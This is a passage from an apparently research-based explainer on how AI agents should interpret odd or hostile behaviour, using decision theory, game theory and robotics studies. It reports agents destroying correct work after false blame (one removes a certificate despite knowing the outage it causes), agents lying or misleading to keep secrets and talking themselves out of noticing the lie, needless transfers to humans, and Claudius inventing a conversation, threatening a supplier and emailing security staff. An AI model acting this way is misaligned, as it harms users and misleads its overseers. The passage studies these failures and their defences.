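The agents also attempted 157 harder airline and retail tasks. GPT-4.1 mini completed 45.5 percent with cooperative customers and 39.5 percent with customers who went off on tangents. Across both sets of tasks, tangents reduced success the most, by an average of 29 percent relative to cooperative customers.

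The ways the agents failed are more likely to remain relevant than their scores. When customers asked for something unavailable, several agents kept rereading the same documentation, looking for a function that didn't exist, and Qwen3 235B more often invented results. When customers went off on tangents, agents more often failed to book anything. Agents apologized much more often to impatient customers, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task and could make the customer wait even longer. In each case, a brief reply and a return to the booking would have served the customer better.

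Difficult customer behaviors are also harder to handle in combination. GPT-4.1 mini handled tangents and incomplete messages well separately, but it completed only 76.1 percent of bookings when the customer combined them.

In the airline and retail tasks, agents also transferred conversations to a human too often, although a transfer wasn't the intended solution in any of the 157 tasks. Customers shouldn't have to wait for a human just because they digressed about their travel plans.

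Companies often train a small model for their own service because it is cheaper to run. Shim's team trained small models on successful conversations with cooperative customers. Before training, the models' success rates were mostly below 4 percent. Afterward, one of them, Qwen2.5 3B, completed 91.6 percent of bookings with cooperative customers, but only 61.2 percent when customers asked for something unavailable and 73.0 percent when they sent incomplete messages.

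The team then trained the same model on equal shares of the four difficult behaviors. Success rose to 85.7 percent with unavailable requests and 78.4 percent with incomplete messages. It also rose slightly with cooperative customers, to 93.5 percent, so in this test, training on difficult customers didn't make the agent worse with easy ones. Adding more incomplete messages to the training data raised success with such messages to 82.3 percent, but small losses elsewhere left the overall average almost the same. These customers were also simulated, and the results don't show how closely they resemble real ones.

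### Colleagues who wrongly blame the agent

A colleague can mislead an agent without meaning to, for example by blaming its work for a fault that lies elsewhere. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models on 365 tasks built around such false accusations. Each test works as follows:

1. The agent either completes a piece of work correctly or takes over correct work from someone else.
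2. A message, file or note blames the work for a later problem but doesn't say what to change.
3. The agent can find evidence that supports the work. The facts that would settle the matter are in an outside system it can't reach.
4. The agent decides what to do. The correct response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.
5. The researchers run a fixed set of checks on the result. Harm is the number of failed checks divided by the total.

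In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate for an error. The certificate is correct and has no replacement, so if the agent removes it, secure connections to the site stop working and all 60 checks fail.

The table shows how often some of the models accepted at least part of the blame and how often they damaged the work enough for a check to fail.

| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work |
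|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In 95 percent of the runs where Qwen 3.5 9B damaged work, it accepted the accusation and acted on it. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely accepted blame, but it damaged work more than three times as often as it accepted blame. In 59 percent of its damaging runs, it first cited the evidence that the work was correct. Mao and colleagues found the same tendency in other models that did well on the test.

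The results don't fully explain this pattern. One plausible explanation is that the agent treats a complaint as a request for action, even after working out that acting would do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it and took the site offline. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent understood the situation would have approved its reasoning and failed to prevent the outage.

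Highly capable models can damage work too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released as a frontier model in July 2026, did so in nearly half its runs. The software around a model also matters, because it determines the model's tools and permissions. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27 percent of runs with one such program and 43 percent with another.

Agents' responses also depend on how the accusation arrives. When it appeared in the project's own files, agents accepted it and made the harmful change in about 40 percent of runs. Average harm was also higher when the accusation came from someone in authority. Surprisingly, agents used the evidence less well when they had just done and checked the work themselves than when they took over earlier work with saved evidence.

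The researchers tried three defenses on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each running with four different programs. The *evidence rule* was an instruction to the agent not to undo checked work unless it could cite new, independently verifiable evidence in the workspace. The *irreversible-action gate* blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The *live-signal gate* applied the same block only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

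| Defense | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work | Average harm, out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4 |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4 |
| Irreversible-action gate | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6 |
| Live-signal gate | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9 |

The live-signal gate reduced average harm by 74 percent. The evidence rule achieved most of that reduction and needs only an added instruction, so it would be a sensible first step for anyone who can't modify the surrounding software.

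Every accusation in these tests was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have received a perfect harm score. The evidence rule comes close to requiring that refusal, because it accepts only evidence in the workspace, and the tests deliberately kept the deciding facts elsewhere. In real work, a colleague with a correct complaint may also be looking at a system the agent can't see. The reduction in harm is large enough to take seriously, but Mao's team left justified complaints for future work, so we don't yet know how much useful correction these defenses would block.

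### Agents that doubt one another

When several people delegate work to their own agents, the agents have to deal with each other. An agent's *principal* is someone whose instructions it is supposed to follow, such as the person it represents. Other people's agents aren't its principals, and they may have reasons to mislead it.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which four employees let their agents divide two projects among them, and a fifth agent represents the manager. Bob has to work on one of the projects, and either Alice or Carol has to join him. Private messages reveal that both women refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. Their agents are supposed to keep this confidential, while another agent repeatedly asks everyone what the real obstacle is. An agent can't be honest, keep the secret and get its employee onto the other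 project all at once.

In the main experiment, 135 agents tried to keep Alice or Carol away from Bob. Of these, 107 made false claims or presented some other true fact as if it were the real reason. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work.

The researchers also looked for signs of distrust in 82 runs with eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files. These runs used a stricter confidentiality instruction. In 60 of them, at least one agent concluded or suspected that another wasn't being truthful. There were 187 such doubts, about half of them firm conclusions and the rest suspicions. Agents raised another 26 doubts but dismissed them.

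About half the doubts were about misrepresentations of what someone had said or agreed to earlier. Agents also grew suspicious when an excuse was too easy to get around, such as when someone refused a whole project because of a scheduling conflict that ruled out only one meeting time.

Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Of the 187 doubts, 134 were about Alice's or Carol's agent, which had something to hide. Under the same strict instruction, 28 percent of these agents made false claims and another 41 percent misled others using true statements. But the judging software recorded only what agents believed, not whether they were right, so nobody can calculate how accurate their suspicions were.

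Agents made their doubts public in 62 percent of cases, told only their own employee in 18 percent, and showed no outward sign of doubt in the rest. In one of the better responses, a Kimi K2.6 agent representing Carol suspected that Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling problem, so it listed times when Alice was free and asked whether she could switch projects. This tested the excuse without accusing anyone of lying. In another run, Alice's agent guessed that Carol might also be avoiding Bob, stopped pressing her to take the project, and privately offered to go to the manager together.

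### What written rules can do

Developers also try to influence such behavior by writing down what they expect. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces *Claude's Constitution*, which describes in detail the values and behavior the company wants from Claude and explains the reasons for them. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training but acknowledges that the model may not always live up to it.

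In experiments by Taraz and colleagues, the effect of a written instruction varied with its wording. With no confidentiality instruction, 71 percent of Alice's and Carol's agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction to keep private matters private cut this to 29 percent, and a stricter, more specific one cut it to 1 percent.

An instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf had no such effect. False claims went from 28 to 30 among 100 agents, too small a change to mean much. The instruction probably failed in part because agents persuaded themselves that their misleading claims weren't lies. In the main experiment, 20 agents recognized in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it, and 18 of them then argued themselves out of that doubt.

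### Scoring messages for trust

A developer can add software that scores every message instead of leaving each agent to decide whom to believe. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks for problems with factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. The system uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much each piece of earlier text influences what a language model computes next. A model calculates these weights in many separate units called heads.

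1. The system gives a language model the message together with the task and the earlier conversation.
2. For each head, it calculates how much attention the message receives.
3. Six small statistical models use this pattern to estimate the probability of each kind of problem.
4. If any probability is above its threshold, the system blocks the message. In doubtful cases about facts, it first consults another model that can search the web.
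5. It keeps a record for each sender. If it flags more than 80 percent of a sender's messages over the latest 20 queries, it removes that agent.

In tests that mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, an older and fairly small model, the system caught 77 to 90 percent of malicious messages. It also flagged about 7 to 10 percent of messages from attack-free tasks that the agents had solved correctly. Adding the system raised the error rate on attack-free tasks by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points.

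The method for choosing the thresholds helps explain these mistakes. If D is the share of bad messages that the system flags and F is the share of good messages that it flags, the researchers choose the threshold that maximizes

D + (1 − F) − F − (1 − D) = 2(D − F)

The formula gives the two shares equal weight, however rare malicious messages are. Suppose 1 message in 100 is malicious, and the system catches 84 percent of malicious messages and flags 7 percent of good ones. These figures are illustrative but close to the test results. In 10,000 messages, the system would flag 84 malicious messages and 693 good ones, so about 89 percent of its alarms would be false.

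Judging each sender by a record of its behavior is much more reliable. In the tests, this method identified every malicious agent and removed no harmless ones. If false alarms occur independently 7 percent of the time, a harmless agent will practically never have 17 of 20 messages flagged.

But false alarms may not be independent, because the checks for relevance, clarity and grammar could repeatedly flag a harmless agent or person who rambles or writes in fragments, like Shim's simulated customers. He et al. tested the system on messages between agents, so this is only a possibility, but a developer who applied it to customers could exclude the people who most need patience. Poor grammar is a reason to ask what someone means, but by itself it is weak evidence of bad intent.

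Agents can also trust each other too much. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied 1,488 conversations in which one agent needed help from another that held sensitive information. For example, an agent preparing a budget needs a team's total pay but not anyone's individual salary. When the researchers set the information holder to trust the other agent more, the pair completed more tasks, but the holder also revealed more than necessary. Dividing up the sensitive information or adding a supervising agent reduced these disclosures. This suggests that an agent should decide separately whether to believe a colleague and how much the colleague needs to know.

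### Suspicion that goes too far

Claudius once became suspicious without good cause. On March 31, 2025, it invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. The next day, it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. After employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

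The people around Claudius were hiding some things from it. The experimenters had told it that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, and Andon Labs was posing as its wholesaler. But the employee who corrected it about Sarah was telling the truth. Claudius trusted its own invented memory over the employee's correction, although it could have checked for a record of the conversation.

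When Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day, it invented a meeting in which security staff explained the episode as a joke. It gave employees this explanation and then returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. This was one incident with an older model, so it can't show how common such behavior is.

An agent can also suspect that the whole situation is a test. Taraz and colleagues ran agents in a simulated company and found substantial suspicion of this kind in some 2026 models. They distinguished between thinking that a colleague is running a test and thinking that the whole workplace is artificial. They counted only the second as awareness of being evaluated, and found that it didn't suppress deception.

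The same suspicion is dangerous when it is wrong. Taraz's team cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about agents operating on the real internet. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that real people were involved. An agent usually loses little by treating a test as real, but it can harm real people if it treats them as part of a test.

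## What should an agent conclude from an unexpected action, and what should it do next?

An agent rarely finds out why someone behaved strangely, but it can estimate how likely each explanation is and compare the downsides of each option under each explanation. The same action is often best under several explanations, and then the agent can act well without knowing which is true.

### A third step into the road

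Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car, returns to the curb, and then does it again. The car stops both times. Its software now estimates a 70 percent chance that the person is confused, a 25 percent chance that they are playing, and a 5 percent chance that they are hostile (the numbers in this example are illustrative). Then the person steps out a third time.

Using Bayes' rule, the car multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance that the person would step out again if that explanation were true. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

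| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a third step | Product | Probability after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confused | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.17 |
| Playing | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| Hostile | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.12 |

The third step is strong evidence against confusion, because a confused person would probably have crossed or given up by now. But it hardly helps to distinguish play from hostility. Play was five times as likely as hostility before the step and is six times as likely after it. The chance of hostility has more than doubled, but only because confusion has become much less likely.

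The car now compares waiting with taking another route. Rerouting costs 3 points, whatever the person wants. Waiting costs 1 point if the person is confused and soon clears the road, 4 if they are playing and keep going, and 10 if they are hostile and the rider is stuck beside them. The expected cost of waiting is:

- Before the third step: 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.2
- After the third step: 0.17 × 1 + 0.71 × 4 + 0.12 × 10 ≈ 4.2

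The car should therefore wait after two steps and reroute after three.

Driving forward is never one of the options. If the designers only gave it a high penalty, a long enough delay or a strong enough suspicion could make it look like the best choice, so it is safer to rule it out before the calculation starts. Even after the third step, there is a one-in-six chance that the person in the road is confused, and hitting a hostile person would be no more acceptable than hitting a confused one.

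### When the motive stops mattering

Rerouting is better than waiting if the person is either playing or hostile. If the chance that the person is confused is below one third, rerouting is better even if play is the only other possible motive. If that chance is above seven ninths, waiting is better even if hostility is the only other possible motive. The relative likelihood of play and hostility matters only between those two values. After the third step, the chance of confusion is 17 percent, so the car can reroute without working out whether the person is playing or hostile.

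The same numbers give the value of learning the pedestrian's motive. A car that knew the motive for certain would wait for a confused person and reroute around anyone else. Before the third step, its average loss would be 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.6, which is 0.6 less than if it always waited. After the third step, its average loss would be about 2.67, only 0.33 less than if it always rerouted. Asking the pedestrian or calling a remote employee is worth at most these reductions, and less if the answer might be wrong.

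Motive may matter again later, for example when the company decides whether to report the person to the police, but that decision can wait until the rider is on the way home.

### Where the probabilities come from

These results depend on the starting probabilities, and an agent can base those on the wrong evidence. Taraz and colleagues examined what the agents suspected about each other in the simulated company described earlier, where two women secretly refused to work with Bob. In 62 of 82 runs, the agent for one of the women considered whether the other woman might also be avoiding him, usually after reasoning from its own employee's secret.

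The guess was correct, because the researchers had given both women the same reason. It also had some basis, since a man who has harassed one colleague may well have harassed another. But an agent that reasons this way might make the same guess about a colleague who really does have a scheduling conflict, so it also needs some evidence about the other person.

A car company could estimate its probabilities from records of what people who stepped out twice did next. Conversation is harder, because nobody has records of how often hostile customers type a given sentence. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system for inferring people's beliefs and goals that gets these estimates from a language model. The model receives a person's supposed belief and goal, along with something they said, and estimates whether the statement is likely. A statement that reflects the speaker's belief is likely if their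 goal is to help, and one that differs from it is likely if their goal is to hinder.

Considering what people believe separately from what they want helps an agent avoid treating honest mistakes as hostile. A customer who gives the wrong departure time may believe it's correct and be trying to help. Jokes are harder to interpret, because a joker says things they don't believe without meaning any harm. An agent that considered only whether people wanted to help or hinder would tend to mistake jokes for hostility.

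### A slip or a signal

Game theorists have a similar problem when a player makes a move that looks like a mistake. Reinhard Selten imagined players with a *trembling hand*, who know what they want to do but have a tiny probability of doing something else. An observer who takes a surprising move for a slip learns nothing from it about the player's next move. In *forward induction*, the observer instead looks for beliefs that would have made the move sensible, then uses them to predict what the player will do next.

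The two readings can lead to opposite choices, as in a game adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. Ann can end the game immediately, which gives her and Bob 2 points each. If she doesn't, each of them goes to one of two cafés without knowing where the other is going. The payoffs here are illustrative:

| | Bob goes to Ann's favorite | Bob goes to his own favorite |
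|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to her favorite | Ann 3, Bob 1 | Both 0 |
| Ann goes to Bob's favorite | Both 0 | Ann 1, Bob 3 |

Bob expects Ann to take the 2 points, but she doesn't. If this was a signal, she must be heading for her own favorite café, because Bob's favorite could earn her at most 1 point. Hers would earn her 3 if Bob is there too, so giving up the 2 points makes sense only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance of finding him there (3 × 2/3 = 2). Bob should therefore go to Ann's favorite and collect 1 point.

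If Ann pressed the wrong button, Bob has no reason to change what he believed before. Suppose he thought she was equally likely to choose either café. Going to his favorite then earns him 1.5 points on average, and going to hers earns 0.5, so he should go to his favorite.

Bob may not know whether Ann's move was a signal or a slip. Let s be the probability he gives to a signal. Ann then goes to Bob's favorite with probability (1 − s)/2. Bob does better by going there himself only if this probability is more than one quarter, so only if s is less than one half. He should therefore treat the move as a signal if he thinks a signal is more likely than a slip.

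A slip becomes a less believable explanation as the surprises continue. If a player slips independently once in every 100 moves, three slips in a row happen once in a million. The game theorist Roger Myerson refined Selten's idea by assuming that slips causing large losses are much rarer than slips causing small ones, so someone who gives up a large sum probably meant to. But repeated mistakes can have one innocent cause. A customer with a sticky keyboard or a failing connection will send many odd messages without intending any of them as a signal.

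The signal reading fails when the observer is wrong about what the other player wants. If Ann likes gambling, or thinks the sure payment is a trick, Bob's inference no longer holds. The signal reading also doesn't help when no belief could justify the move. If Ann had turned down 4 points, neither café could have made up for the loss, and Bob couldn't infer a sensible plan from her choice.

People may not interpret surprises this way either. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) had 50 students play against a computer that often made a surprising first move. The students knew that the computer always played a best response to some plan they might follow, and that it didn't learn from one game to the next.

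In one of the games, the computer could take 3 points at the start but passed the turn to the student. If the student continued, the computer could stop with 2 points or go on and hope for 4. A player who has just refused 3 points has no reason to stop for 2, so forward induction suggests the computer is after the 4 and the student should continue. In another version, the computer refused 2 points and could later stop with 3, so under forward induction the student should end the game. Students did continue more often in the first version.

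A third version undermined this apparent success. It shortened the first game to begin with the student's move, so the computer had refused nothing. A student using forward induction should stop in this version. But only six of the 50 students continued more often in the full game than in the shortened one, and 24 did the opposite. Most of them were probably considering only the rest of the game. A computer that can stop with only 2 points has more reason to gamble than one that can stop with 3, whatever it did earlier. Ghosh's team found no conclusive evidence of forward induction.

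A follow-up, *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), again found a tendency toward forward induction overall, but little strategic reasoning of any kind. Only 13 of its 50 participants stopped in more than half of their rounds of the shortened game.

These experiments tested how people interpret surprising moves, not why people make them. Still, if few people look for a hidden plan behind someone else's move, it would be risky for an agent to assume there is one behind a passerby's odd behavior.

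### When every explanation is wrong

Suppose the pedestrian steps out a third time, holds up a palm to the car and points down the road. A human driver would suspect a warning, perhaps about a fallen cable around the bend. The car's list of explanations includes only confusion, play and hostility. Suppose the car estimates the probability of this gesture as 0.001 if the person is confused, 0.002 if they are playing and 0.001 if they are hostile.

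Bayes' rule still gives 56 percent confused, 40 percent playing and 4 percent hostile. Because the rule divides by the total probability, these figures don't show how poorly all three explanations predicted the gesture, which had only about a 1 in 800 chance under them combined. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, make the general point that such probabilities rank the explanations but don't show that any of them is correct.

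Adding a "none of these" option makes the failure visible. Suppose the option starts at 2 percent, with the other three reduced in proportion, and assigns a 10 percent chance to any broad kind of behavior. After the raised palm, its probability rises to 62 percent. After an ordinary third step, it would have been about 1 percent, so adding the option barely affects the cases the list already covers. These numbers are illustrative too, and the 10 percent is the hardest to choose. If it is too high, the agent will give up on good explanations too easily.

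Without such an option, an agent can stay wrong forever. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) considers an agent that has to choose the same action as another player. Its only hypothesis is that the player alternates between right and left, starting with right. If the player actually starts with left, the agent chooses wrongly every time but keeps believing its choices are right, because it has no other hypothesis.

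Albrecht and Ramamoorthy developed a test that can reject a hypothesis without needing a better one:

1. Record what the other agent does and what the hypothesis predicted at each step.
2. Score how well the actions fit the predictions.
3. Use the hypothesis to generate many imaginary sequences of actions, and score those in the same way.
4. Reject the hypothesis if the real score would be very unusual among the imaginary ones. The researchers used a threshold of 1 percent.

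In simulations with agents whose behavior didn't depend on their partner, the test was often close to 100 percent accurate, and each step took less than 10 milliseconds. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of score. A score that compared only how often each action occurred overall rarely detected a false hypothesis by itself, because the agents' long-run frequencies were all alike. Similarly, a shop agent that only counted a customer's questions and complaints might miss that they were coming in a strange order.

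The test was less reliable with agents that reacted to their partner. It accepted many false hypotheses because it was based only on the other agent's responses to whatever its partner happened to do, so wrong predictions about situations that never arose went undetected. When the partner acted at random, the other agent showed more of its behavior and accuracy improved, although it remained fairly low for some agents. This is a good argument for small, harmless experiments, such as the cook stepping aside to see whether a motionless partner will move.

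When an agent has rejected its hypotheses, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it build a new one or fall back on a default plan, such as the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. For the car, that would mean staying where it is and getting a human to look at the scene.

Robots that help people carry out physical tasks can use a similar check. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot calculates how well each goal it knows explains the person's movements. If every goal scores below a threshold, the robot concludes that the person has a goal it doesn't know. It then learns the new goal so that it can help the next time.

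The check can also miss that the list of explanations is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a wrong explanation may fit fairly well, so that the robot attributes the difference to slight noise. A long and flexible list makes this more likely, because something on it will nearly always fit. More observations, from more varied situations, make it harder for one wrong explanation to fit them all. Even then, the robot can't tell from low confidence whether it is wrong about people's goals or about how people pursue them.

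### Predictions that lose confidence

An agent can respond to failed predictions before it knows why they failed. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy et al., 2018), a drone tracked how well it predicted where a person would walk and became more cautious when its predictions were poor.

The drone assumes that the person is heading for some goal. Each possible action has a value Q, which is higher when the action leads there more directly. The predicted probability of an action is

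P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all possible actions

The number β controls how strongly the prediction favors the better actions, from every action being equally likely at β = 0 to the best one being almost certain at a very high β. Other researchers often call β the person's rationality, but Fisac's team treats it as the robot's confidence in its own model. A person who takes a strange route therefore isn't necessarily irrational. The robot's model may be missing where they are going or what they are avoiding.

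Suppose the person can take a normal action or a surprising one, and the normal one is worth 2 more. The drone starts with even odds that β is 2 or 0.1. These values are illustrative. At β = 2, the surprising action has a 1.8 percent chance, and at β = 0.1 it has a 45 percent chance. If the person then does something surprising, the probability of the low β becomes

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.018) ≈ 0.96

Confidence returns more slowly because a normal action is likely under either value of β, with a 98 percent chance at the high β and a 55 percent chance at the low one. Each normal action therefore multiplies the odds of the high β by only about 1.8.

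| What the drone has observed | Probability of the low β | Predicted chance that the next action is normal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 77% |
| One surprise | 96% | 57% |
| One surprise, then three normal actions | 81% | 63% |
| One surprise, then six normal actions | 44% | 79% |

It takes about six normal actions to make up for one surprise. This imbalance is useful near people, because a confident mistake can hurt someone, while a few seconds of extra caution only cause delay. But it could also keep the agent cautious for too long. With the same numbers, 20 surprises in a row would take about 111 normal actions to undo. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by letting the belief drift slowly back toward even odds between observations, so that old surprises count for less. The fixed-share rule in TALENTS, the cooking agent described earlier, has the same effect.

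When the drone's confidence, β, drops, its prediction of where the person might go spreads over more of the room. The planner rejects any point on its path where it estimates more than a 1 percent chance of a collision, so the drone keeps farther away from a person it can't predict and flies closer again once its predictions improve. The drone can also consider several possible goals while it estimates β. If none of them explains the person's movements, β drops, so the drone doesn't have to rely on any of them.

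The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three situations and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adjusting drone with one that always had high confidence (β = 10) and one that always had low confidence (β = 0.05):

- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew, all three drones did about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adjusting drone almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to the person, and both took longer to reach their destination.
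- When people visited two known goals and then walked to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adjusting drone finished several seconds sooner.

The coffee spill is the closest case to strange but permitted behavior, because the person had a good reason that the drone couldn't detect. Permanently low confidence didn't make the drone safest, so designers can't assume that a more suspicious setting is safer.

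The recordings couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't react either. That assumption is reasonable for someone walking around a spill, but not for someone playing with the machine. A pedestrian who jumps out every time a car starts to move is highly predictable once the car considers that the pedestrian is responding to it. A car that only lowered β would treat the jumps as near-random motion and miss the pattern. An agent with low confidence should become cautious right away and also look for a better explanation.

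Fisac's team also approximated the risk of a whole flight by the risk at its riskiest moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, because several smaller risks can add up. To compensate, their drone constantly replans as the person moves.

### Continue, widen margins, ask, escalate or withdraw

*Continuing* is the right response when the oddity doesn't stop the task or endanger anyone, as with an idle partner in the kitchen or a customer who chats about the weather. It keeps the service going and gives a joker little encouragement. It fails when the odd behavior is a warning, like the raised palm, or a sign that the agent has misjudged the situation, as when KataGo kept playing normally while its opponent surrounded its stones.

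*Widening margins* means slowing down, keeping more distance or sticking to steps that the agent can undo. A software agent can save a copy of a file before changing it, or hold a booking without charging the customer. Wider margins suit nearly every motive because they give a confused person more room and a hostile one fewer chances to do damage, and the agent doesn't have to accuse anybody. But extra margin doesn't clear a blocked road, and an agent that keeps adding it may freeze or teach people that they can take advantage of it.

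*Asking* is worthwhile when the answer could change what the agent does. "Are you still there?" is worth asking if the agent will cancel the booking when nobody replies, but not if it will wait either way. The best questions have answers the agent can check. For example, an agent in Claudius's position could ask to see the votes for its supposed new boss. Asking about motives achieves little, because a prankster can lie about them.

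Asking about a behavior can also encourage it. Many of the children in the Osaka mall wanted to see the robot react, and each polite request to let it pass gave them another reaction. An immediate question may also just interrupt a customer who has sent only half a message.

*Escalating* to a human makes sense when the human has information, authority or abilities that the agent lacks, as when a prankster traps a driverless car with traffic cones. It achieves nothing if the human can see no more than the agent can. It also fails when many agents need help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. An agent therefore needs something safe to do while it waits and a plan in case no answer comes.

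*Withdrawing* ends the encounter, which protects the agent and anyone with it even if they never learn what the other person wanted. It requires a way out, which the rider in San Francisco didn't have when two men blocked the car. Withdrawing can also be unsafe or unfair to someone who needs help. If the pedestrian who keeps stepping into the road is disoriented, a car that reroutes should at least report that someone may be in danger.

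In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) had the mall robot leave before children obstructed it, because asking them to move hadn't worked. Its risk estimate, described earlier, didn't include the children's motives. The robot would leave whether they were curious, bored or angry, so it only had to predict whether trouble was coming.

The right moment to leave depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose, for illustration, that the mall loses two minutes of the robot's service when it leaves and ten when children obstruct it. If leaving always prevents the obstruction, the robot should go when the chance of one is above 2/10, or 20 percent. At exactly that threshold, four out of five departures are unnecessary, and some of them disappoint children who only wanted to talk. If the mall lost 40 minutes of service per obstruction because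 children often damaged the robot, the threshold would drop to 5 percent, and up to 19 departures in 20 could be unnecessary.

An agent can withdraw by pausing the interaction instead of leaving. Shelly, a robot with a shell, reacts to rough treatment by pulling in its head and limbs and stopping all interaction for a while. When the pause was the right length, this reduced abuse and kept children engaged. The children are also still there when the pause ends, so the robot can find out whether they have calmed down.

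A robot that leaves early gets no such evidence. If it leaves whenever the estimated risk passes 20 percent, nobody learns how many of the children it left would have behaved well, so a biased estimate can go uncorrected indefinitely. The operator could have the robot stay in a small, randomly chosen share of borderline cases, with an adult nearby, and compare what happens with what the robot predicted.

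## How can an agent avoid being exploited without becoming paranoid?

An agent that stops whenever it is unsure avoids many mistakes, but anyone can stall it by keeping it unsure. If it pushes back instead, it may hurt someone who was merely confused. Researchers have studied this trade-off in crowds, on roads, in poker and in simple games of cooperation, and found that extra caution didn't always make the agent safer.

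### Why a cautious robot freezes

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy cafeteria and assumes each person might go anywhere. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, one person could reach any point in a circle of about 25 square meters within two seconds. With several people nearby, these circles soon cover the whole floor. The robot finds no safe path and stops, although people are walking through the same room without trouble. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the *freezing robot problem*.

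Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting people's movements more accurately wouldn't solve the problem, even if the robot could predict each person's path perfectly. If three people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, and it knows their exact paths but treats them as fixed, it finds no gap. The three would probably move apart a little if the robot came forward, but the predictions leave out how people respond to it.

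Trautman's model therefore predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × p(person 2's path) × …

The separate probabilities describe where each would go if the others weren't there. The factor ψ is close to 1 when everyone keeps well apart, and much smaller when any two paths come too close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, observes what people do and recalculates.

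Suppose a person walking toward the robot has an 80 percent chance of continuing straight and a 20 percent chance of moving aside. If the robot also goes straight, let ψ be 0.05 for the first case and 0.95 for the second. Multiplying each probability by its ψ gives 0.04 and 0.19, so the model now gives an 83 percent chance that the person will move aside. This estimate assumes that people avoid collisions. It will be wrong about someone who is looking at a phone or wants to block the robot, so the robot has to keep checking as it approaches.

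Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, they ran a robot 488 times across six meters of floor among people getting lunch. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. The team counted those runs as unsafe.

A robot planner that predicted no cooperation from people was unsafe in 63 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for the best planner that predicted people would make room. The first planner kept the robot close to the walls to avoid the crowd, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough there to avoid collisions. Another planner drove the robot straight ahead and slowed or stopped it for anyone in the way. It was always safe, but it couldn't get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square meter.

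The comparison between 63 and 19 percent is somewhat unfair, because the planner that expected no cooperation ran more often in dense crowds. In the other planner's mix of crowds, it would have been unsafe about 48 percent of the time, based on the failure rates that Trautman's team gives for each density, which is still much higher than 19 percent. The operator walking nearby may also have encouraged people to keep clear of the robot.

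Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) later tried to reduce freezing with *Frozone*, a method that has the robot predict where it might get stuck and steer around that area. They report over 80 percent less freezing in difficult situations than with earlier methods.

When a collision was imminent, Trautman's robot stopped and turned in place to look for a clear path. One cafeteria customer noticed this and teased the robot by repeatedly stepping around to stay in front of it. The robot's model helps only when people are willing to make room.

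### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

Making room for a slow robot barely inconveniences people. A pedestrian who lets a car go first may lose several seconds, and has little reason to wait if the car will always stop.

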